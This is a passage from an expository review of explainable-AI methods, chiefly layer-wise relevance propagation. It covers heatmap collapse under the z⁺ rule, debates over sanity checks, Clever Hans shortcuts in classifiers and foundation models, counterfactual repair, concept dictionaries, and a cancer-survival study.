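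The classifier's heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late convolution layer, so the numbers don't directly apply to LRP. Akter and colleagues' argument applies more widely. They treat consistency, overlap with the right object and faithfulness as separate properties, and point out that a heatmap can consistently highlight a shortcut.

### Heatmaps that ignore the last layers

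The most serious empirical objection to LRP is the failure that Sixt and Landgraf found with z⁺, which these tests can easily miss. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) had already explained the same photograph for two different classes. With the z⁺ rule on VGG-16, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. They repeated the comparison on 200 photographs, using the correct class and a random one, and measured the similarity of the heatmaps with SSIM, which equals 1 for identical images. The affected methods scored very close to 1 and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. The last layer determines which class the network chooses, so a heatmap that hardly depends on that layer cannot explain the choice.

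This happens because there are no negative numbers. Suppose that in every layer, neuron A sends 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below it and 30% to the second, while neuron B sends 40% and 60%.

| Layers passed | Starting from A | Starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 : 30 | 40 : 60 |
| 2 | 61 : 39 | 52 : 48 |
| 3 | 58 : 42 | 56 : 44 |

Each layer mixes the shares again and shrinks the difference between the two starting points to 30% of its previous size, so the difference is negligible after ten layers.

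In a real network, each propagation step multiplies the relevance by a matrix, and under z⁺ no entry of that matrix is negative. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the product of a long chain of such matrices approaches rank 1. A rank-1 matrix turns every starting vector into the same heatmap, up to a scaling factor. Fully connected layers satisfy the conditions. Convolutions mix only neighbouring positions, so their product approaches rank 1 more slowly.

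They also measured the collapse directly by sending two random relevance vectors back through a network and comparing their directions. For z⁺, the median cosine similarity exceeded 0.999999 even in a network with six layers. The rules differ considerably:

| Rule | Collapse towards one heatmap |
|---|---|
| z⁺, including deep Taylor decomposition | Yes, by proof and in the experiments |
| LRP-αβ with α = 2, β = 1 | Yes, in the experiments |
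| LRP-αβ with α = 5, β = 4 | Considerable on the classifier ResNet-50, weaker on VGG-16 |
| LRP-0, equivalent to gradient × input | No |
| LRP-0 in fully connected layers, LRP-αβ in convolutions | Partly avoided on VGG-16, not on ResNet-50 |

Mixing rules helped on VGG-16, but the upper layers could only make whole regions of the heatmap stronger or weaker, not highlight different details within them. Sixt and colleagues did not test LRP-γ, but with a large γ it is close to z⁺, so the problem should return.

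They suggest that few people had noticed because the usual test images show only one kind of object. On such an image, a heatmap that marks the object looks right whichever class it is supposed to explain, and it also scores well on pixel-flipping.

### The reply from Montavon's group

Sixt and colleagues had also used a check that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. It replaces the network's weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer, and measures how much the heatmap changes. Binder, Weber, Montavon and three co-authors criticized this check in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022).

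Binder and colleagues begin with a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and LRP do badly on tests that randomize the network's weights. But when the researchers blurred the regions of 1,000 photographs that each method marked as most relevant, the networks' outputs fell faster for these two methods than for the gradient, gradient × input or integrated gradients. They give a two-part explanation for this conflict.

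A method that produced pure noise would get an excellent score in the randomization check. The check uses SSIM, which depends on how two images vary together, and unrelated noise patterns do not vary together. The method would therefore appear highly sensitive to the weights. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, so gradient-based methods have an unfair advantage.

Randomization also leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower, untouched layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, randomizing the layers above can't make the lake affect the output. Some networks have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, so randomizing that layer barely alters the output. Even without skip connections, strongly active neurons usually remain influential. If the activations in one group of neurons are three times as large as those in another group of the same size,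 and the first group's contribution to a randomly weighted neuron is positive, the second group's contribution exceeds it only about 10% of the time. A faithful heatmap should therefore keep some of its structure after randomization.

Binder and colleagues still accept the check as a yes-or-no test of whether randomization affects an explanation, but they reject using it to rank methods that pass. This is a good argument against preferring gradient × input to LRP just because gradient × input heatmaps change more.

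The reply does not answer the main objection. Neither argument addresses the proof that non-negative matrices collapse towards rank 1. Nor do they explain why, in one trained network with all its weights intact, the heatmaps for a correct and a random class were almost identical across 200 photographs. Shared features, such as those of cats and dogs, can hardly account for that. The z⁺ rule comes close to failing even the yes-or-no test, since its heatmaps stayed nearly the same after Sixt and colleagues randomized some of the convolution layers. In their own demonstration on VGG-16, Binder and colleagues used LRP-0 near the output and LRP-γ in the convolutions, with γ falling from 1.0 to 0.01. The reply therefore supports a careful mixture of rules much better than it supports z⁺.

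### Stability against sensitivity

In later work, Montavon and his colleagues accept part of the criticism. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (Maeß, Montavon and colleagues, 2025) cites the collapse as an observed phenomenon. It also adds the requirement of target sensitivity, the ability to give different explanations for different outputs, and the even heatmap fails this requirement.

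For one image, they put the heatmaps of all classes into a matrix, one column per class, with each column scaled to add up to 1. The singular values of this matrix, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, measure how strongly it amplifies different patterns. A small σ₁ limits noise, so 1/σ₁ measures stability. If all the columns are the same, every singular value except σ₁ is zero, so the combined size of the singular values measures sensitivity. The overall score multiplies the two:

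√(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁

The score is 1 if every class has the same heatmap. It would be about 32 for 1,000 classes whose heatmaps were equally concentrated and did not overlap.

In LRP, γ controls the balance. The neuron from the earlier example has inputs (2, 1, 1) and weights (1, 1, −1). Under LRP-0 it receives 2 units of relevance and passes on 2, 1 and −1, a total of 4 units ignoring signs, so relevance grows by a factor of 2. With γ = 0.25 the factor is 1.73, and with z⁺ it is 1. Over ten layers of such neurons, the upper limits on this growth are 1,024, about 236, and 1. The z⁺ rule has no negative entries, which is why it both suppresses noise and loses information about the class.

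Maeß and colleagues used 100 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, to look for a compromise. LRP did best at γ = 0.04, with a median score of 1.24. Integrated gradients scored 1.26, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 1.31. All three scores are much closer to 1 than to 32, so even at the best settings, a single pattern dominates the heatmaps of all the classes with each method.

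Under pixel-flipping, however, γ = 0.3 scored best. Maeß and colleagues use the same value to illustrate heatmaps that are clean but may no longer distinguish between classes. They advise caution in generalizing from any particular measure.

### Judging explanations by a task

*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* sets pixel-flipping aside for a different reason. The test compares rankings of the same features, but newer explanations may use wave patterns or parts of shapes instead of pixels. Removing ten pixels and removing ten wave patterns take away different kinds and amounts of information, so the resulting curves have no common scale. Montavon and his co-authors therefore test whether an explanation helps with practical tasks, each with its own measure of success. In one task, they use the explanation to guide the removal of a misleading watermark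 from training images. They then train a new model on the cleaned images and measure its accuracy on test images where the watermark no longer predicts the class.

This makes very different methods comparable, and accuracy after retraining matters to users in a way that the area under a curve does not. But a method can succeed for reasons other than faithfulness. In the watermark task, the experimenters use a mask of the watermark's location to rank the units of each explanation by overlap, then remove the highest-ranked ones. Someone looking for an unknown fault has no such mask. Units that separate the watermark cleanly from the digit also have a large advantage, even if their relevance scores are poor. The task therefore tests sufficiency at least as much as faithfulness.

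A task can also be too easy to show that a heatmap has collapsed. Sixt and colleagues give the example of detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features are enough to predict it and the scans contain no conflicting evidence. An explanation that ignores the last layers could do well on this task but still mislead a doctor whose patient shows signs of two diseases.

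## What explanations are used for

In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues concentrate on using explanations to check trained models and to learn from scientific data. Someone checking a model already knows what a sound decision looks like and compares the explanation with it. A scientist hopes that the network has learned a pattern nobody knows yet, and uses the explanation to identify it.

### The horse and the copyright tag

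The best-known check compared two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2012, a public collection of photographs. One was a deep network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older and simpler type of model. Both recognized horses about equally well, but in the LRP heatmaps the deep network's relevance followed the outline of the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's fell mostly on a copyright tag.

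About a fifth of the horse pictures carried the tag, according to *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, the history on BIFOLD's website. The classifier no longer recognized the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it changed its answer from "car" to "horse" when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car. The Clever Hans effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums.

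Test accuracy could not reveal the fault because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures. The tag marked horses in both sets, so a classifier that used it scored as well as one that recognized the animal. Distinguishing the two classifiers would require pictures of horses without the tag, or of the tag without horses, and nobody collects such pictures without already suspecting the tag. Once someone suspects it, Montavon and colleagues suggest removing the tag from the training images, or adding it to other classes, and then retraining.

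### Flaws that spread from foundation models

The horse classifier had a single task, but many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained, often without task labels. It turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, on which developers train small classifiers. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for the horse classifier's fault in such models in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. Montavon was a corresponding author, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

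A foundation model of this kind has no class score to explain, so the team used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that explains why a network represents two images as similar. BiLRP divides the similarity among pairs of features, one from each image. For example, if the representation is the single number x₁ + x₂, the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 3) have a similarity of 3 × 4 = 12, which BiLRP splits into 2 × 1, 2 × 3, 1 × 1 and 1 × 3.

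The preprint's medical example simulates the early COVID-19 pandemic, when few scans of infected patients existed. The team combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health with 535 from a COVID-19 collection on GitHub. They trained a classifier on the representations of PubMedCLIP, a medical foundation model. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every older X-ray correctly, but its accuracy was only 75.2% on the GitHub images, where it gave false positives for 40% of the patients without COVID-19. BiLRP, which had no information about which collection a scan came from, traced the similarity between infected patients' scans to written annotations on the images.

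The team found similar shortcuts in three general-purpose models, which they tested on classifying types of truck and fish. They then measured accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer helped. They inserted a logo into every truck image, kept only the fish images with people in them, and rebalanced the fish classes.

| Model and task | Feature behind the similarity | Original accuracy | Accuracy without the shortcut |
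|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trucks | Text in a logo | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR, fish | People | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins, fish | People | 83.1% | 75.6% |

These losses are small compared with the failure on X-rays. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the shortcuts largely to the training methods. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and printed words and faces make this easier. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same image, and can do so using only a person in the centre.

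A classifier built on a foundation model receives only the model's representation. If that representation contains a lot of information about people and little about fish, a fish classifier will tend to rely on the people, even where they are only weakly linked to the class. Retraining the classifier can't restore information that the representation lacks. Every classifier built on the same model has the same weakness, which is why BIFOLD warned of unexpected malfunctions across many applications when it announced the study.

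The second half of the study covers anomaly detection, in which a model learns what intact products look like and flags anything different. One simple detector compared each image pixel by pixel with intact examples. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed defects and false alarms, was 0.92. The team added a virtual layer that converts the image into wave patterns and back, which leaves the prediction unchanged but lets LRP assign relevance to the waves. LRP showed that part of the anomaly score came from very fine detail in the background. Switching to a better method of resizing images, which smooths such detail away, lowered the F1 score to 0.80 and raised the share of missed defects from 4% to 26%.

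*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reported Clever Hans effects in every anomaly detector it examined. Kauffmann and colleagues later said that they were the first to show these effects in unsupervised learning, but given the 2020 result, their claim holds at most for foundation models.

### Repairing a model with counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is a version of an input changed just enough to receive a different prediction. For example, if a network has learned to detect smiles from a copyright tag, the counterfactual changes the tag and leaves the mouth unchanged.

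Counterfactuals can expose faults that heatmaps miss, such as a model's dependence on size, colour or the absence of a feature. One case comes from toxicity tests that count follicles in rat ovaries. Biologists tell a growing follicle from an early-stage one by its layers of cells, but growing follicles are also usually bigger. In a dataset of 1,507 images, size alone is enough to classify 82% correctly. A heatmap that highlights the follicle doesn't show whether the model relied on its size or its layers, but a counterfactual that changes only the size does.

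Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, turned this into a repair method called counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). Montavon was the corresponding author. The method repeats four steps:

1. Generate a counterfactual for each training image.
2. Ask a teacher, either a person or another model, whether the true class has changed.
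3. If it has not, add the counterfactual to the training data with its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier.

The team decides when to stop by tracking the proportion of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts. They can't use validation accuracy for this because the validation images usually contain the same false cue.

They tested CFKD on five tasks. They measured accuracy separately for each combination of class and cue and averaged the results, so a classifier that used only the cue would score 50%.

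| Task | False cue | Before repair | Best other method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7 | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer cells in tissue | Hospital | 55.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicle stage | Follicle size | 65.9 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

Bender and colleagues note that the competing methods had an advantage because they received perfect labels showing which images contained the cue. But CFKD also had a large advantage, because its teacher in most experiments was a model trained on data without the artificial correlation. Anyone who has such a model already has a better classifier than the one being repaired. A human teacher also improved the classifier in the square task, though with a much weaker false cue. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier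 to chance performance, which shows that the gains came from the teacher's knowledge and not simply from the extra images.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared CFKD with four other methods on small datasets with strong false cues. They again found CFKD the most consistently effective, but both had worked on the earlier CFKD paper, so this is not independent confirmation. The other four methods need labels for the false cue, which people rarely have time to produce. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters heatmaps to find such groups automatically, performed poorly on complex features and very rare groups. The validation sets also contained so few exceptions to the false cue that the researchers could not choose settings reliably.

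### Explaining a prediction with known patterns

CFKD adds images to the training data. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (October 2026) instead removes the misleading part from the images. Its method, DictXAI, starts with a dictionary of patterns d₁, d₂, … in the same format as the input, such as pen strokes for images of digits. The method has three steps.

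First, it rewrites the input x as a weighted sum of a few patterns, by finding the weights αⱼ that minimize

½‖Σⱼ αⱼdⱼ − x‖² + λ Σⱼ |αⱼ|

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction and the second pushes most of the weights to zero. Second, DictXAI keeps the remainder, d₀ = x − Σⱼ αⱼdⱼ, as an additional pattern. The sum then equals the original input exactly, and so the prediction doesn't change. Third, it divides each pixel's relevance Rᵢ among the patterns in proportion to what they contributed to that pixel:

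Rⱼ = Σᵢ (αⱼdⱼ)ᵢ / xᵢ · Rᵢ

Take an input of two pixels, (3, 2), and a dictionary with the patterns (1, 1) and (1, 0). With λ = 0.1, the weights are 2 and 0.9, and the remainder is (0.1, 0). If the model computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ = 10, the pixels have relevance 6 and 4. The first pattern receives 2/3 of the 6 and all of the 4, which makes 8. The second pattern receives 1.8 and the remainder receives 0.2, so the total is still 10.

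The team ran the watermark task on MNIST digits. They added a stripe, a dotted line or a small signature to every training image of a 6, removed the patterns that overlapped most with the watermark and retrained. For comparison, they used LRP to remove single pixels.

| Watermark | Patterns removed at peak accuracy | Pixels removed at peak accuracy (LRP) | DictXAI's gap to a model trained on clean data |
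|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | 2.8% (about 11 of 400) | 7.5% (about 59 of 784) | 0.7 points |
| Dotted line | 5.8% (about 23) | 9.6% (about 75) | 0.0 points |
| Signature | 1.0% (4) | 5.7% (about 45) | 0.2 points |

The dictionary separates the watermark from the digit well, and the cleaned images look almost natural, whereas removing pixels leaves grey patches with sharp edges. But the researchers supplied the watermark's location, so the test shows that the method can remove a watermark but does not show that it can discover one. The paper also describes the training inconsistently, as training a new model from scratch in the main text and as fine-tuning the contaminated one in the supplement.

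A test on electrocardiograms (ECGs) comes closer to discovery. The QRS complex is the sharp spike in each heartbeat, and a wide one can indicate heart disease. The team trained a network on 104,212 recordings to tell narrow complexes from wide ones, leaving out borderline cases, and it reached 95% accuracy. Ordinary LRP heatmaps highlighted the tall parts of the signal, which showed where the relevant evidence was but not that width mattered. DictXAI, using a dictionary of 300,000 waveforms of known width, showed that the network mainly detected wide complexes and classified a recording as narrow when it found none.

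From this the researchers predicted that noise would hide wide complexes and shift the output towards "narrow". Moderate noise did that, but extreme noise reversed the effect. A wearable monitor with this fault could report a normal heartbeat for a patient with slow conduction. The researchers measured the shift in one network's scores, but not how many patients it would miss. Still, an explanation that leads to a correct prediction about new conditions is better evidence than a heatmap that only looks plausible.

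### Concepts inside or outside the network

Schnake, Montavon and their co-authors give several reasons for defining concepts in the input rather than in a network's hidden layers, where many researchers look for them. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a label for a neuron may be wrong. Networks with different architectures have different hidden layers, which makes their concepts hard to compare, whereas an input feature such as a pen stroke is the same for every network. If someone removes a false concept from a hidden layer, the network may relearn it in another way during later training, but it can't relearn a watermark that has been removed from the data.

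Sparse autoencoders partly address the first of these reasons. Researchers train these additional networks on a hidden layer to split its activity into concepts with one meaning each. The DictXAI researchers object that this adds a second model to the explanation, and that its encoder may fail on unfamiliar inputs. Even if the concepts were perfectly separated, the other two reasons would still apply.

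Using hidden layers is most justified where dictionaries don't work. DictXAI needs inputs of a fixed size, so it can't yet handle raw text. The number of patterns it needs can also grow exponentially with input size, and a concept such as sarcasm isn't a sum of input patterns. A dictionary seems better for ECGs, where cardiologists already have names for the relevant shapes.

### What explanation added to a cancer study

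Doctors want explanations for both of the tutorial's uses, to check a model and to learn from it. In *Decoding pan-cancer treatment outcomes using multimodal real-world data and explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Keyl, Keyl and colleagues, including Montavon, studied 15,726 patients with 38 types of solid cancer at University Hospital Essen. They trained one neural network to predict survival and another to predict the time until the next treatment, using 350 variables from medical records, laboratory tests, CT scans and tumour genetics.

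The first set of results covers prediction alone, measured by the concordance index, which is the proportion of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order (0.5 is chance). The survival network scored 0.76 over all patients. Averaged over cancer types, it scored 0.75, compared with 0.56 for standard tumour staging and 0.69 for a conventional survival model, a Cox model with ten variables. Keyl and colleagues call their network "the xAI model" in these comparisons, but it would have scored the same without any explanation. The Cox comparison is relevant to Rudin's question of whether a readable model would do as well. The Cox model did not, though a readable model with more variables might have come closer.

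LRP then divided each patient's predicted risk among the variables. Across all patients, 114 of the 350 variables accounted for 90% of the relevance, which could help a clinic decide what to measure. The same value could also affect the predicted risk differently in different patients. A high level of C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation, added more to the risk when the patient had few platelets. The team found 1,373 such interactions among 8,294 pairs of variables by comparing the shares of thousands of patients, since one patient's shares can't show an interaction.

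To check these results, the team repeated the analysis on 3,288 lung cancer patients from a US database. The average effects of the variables agreed closely between the two datasets (correlation 0.9). They also agreed with a conventional Cox model, which is reassuring but means that the simpler model would have found them too. The interactions are more original, but their correlation between the datasets was only 0.59. Neither result shows what would happen if a doctor changed one of these values, because LRP explains the network's prediction and not the disease.

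### Highlighted because it matters, or because it stands out

All these uses assume that relevance depends on what the model has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this assumption with the horse case in mind. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first condition, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third.

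The networks from the first condition relied on the watermark. Their AUROC, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common on cats and dogs. But their heatmaps did not highlight the watermark much more than those of the other networks. In all three conditions, the watermarked area received about twice the average relevance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. For the five explanation methods, including two versions of LRP, the presence of a watermark explained 45–67% of the variation, while whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative during training explained only 2–3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no network, produced a similar pattern.

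The team also inverted the colour encoding, so that bright pixels had low values but the pictures stayed the same. With LRP-ε, the watermark now received less relevance than the same area without it, as one would expect of a rule close to gradient × input, which multiplies by the pixel's value. With LRP-αβ, the watermark still received more.

Clark and colleagues conclude that visual salience drives these explanations more than anything the model has learned. This conclusion calls for some caution because they used one type of network and did not try the mixtures of rules that Montavon and his co-authors recommend. They also took absolute values, which discards the difference between evidence for and against a class. And a watermark can affect a prediction without being informative. Networks that had never seen one became less accurate when it appeared, so some of the relevance assigned to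 it was probably faithful. But this doesn't explain the results for networks trained with an uninformative watermark. Their accuracy hardly changed with or without it, yet their heatmaps highlighted it almost as strongly as those of the networks that depended on it.

The conclusion about the horse classifier holds because the researchers removed the tag and pasted it onto a car, and the classifier's answer changed both times. The heatmap alone would not have been enough. The truck pictures are some evidence that heatmaps reflect more than salience. On the same pair of garbage trucks, BiLRP highlighted the logo for CLIP but the truck itself for SimCLR and Barlow Twins, whereas an edge filter would give the same result for all three models. But the drop in accuracy after Kauffmann and colleagues inserted logos is stronger evidence that CLIP relied on them. A highlighted artefact is a good reason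 to test whether a model relies on it, but researchers still need to run the test.
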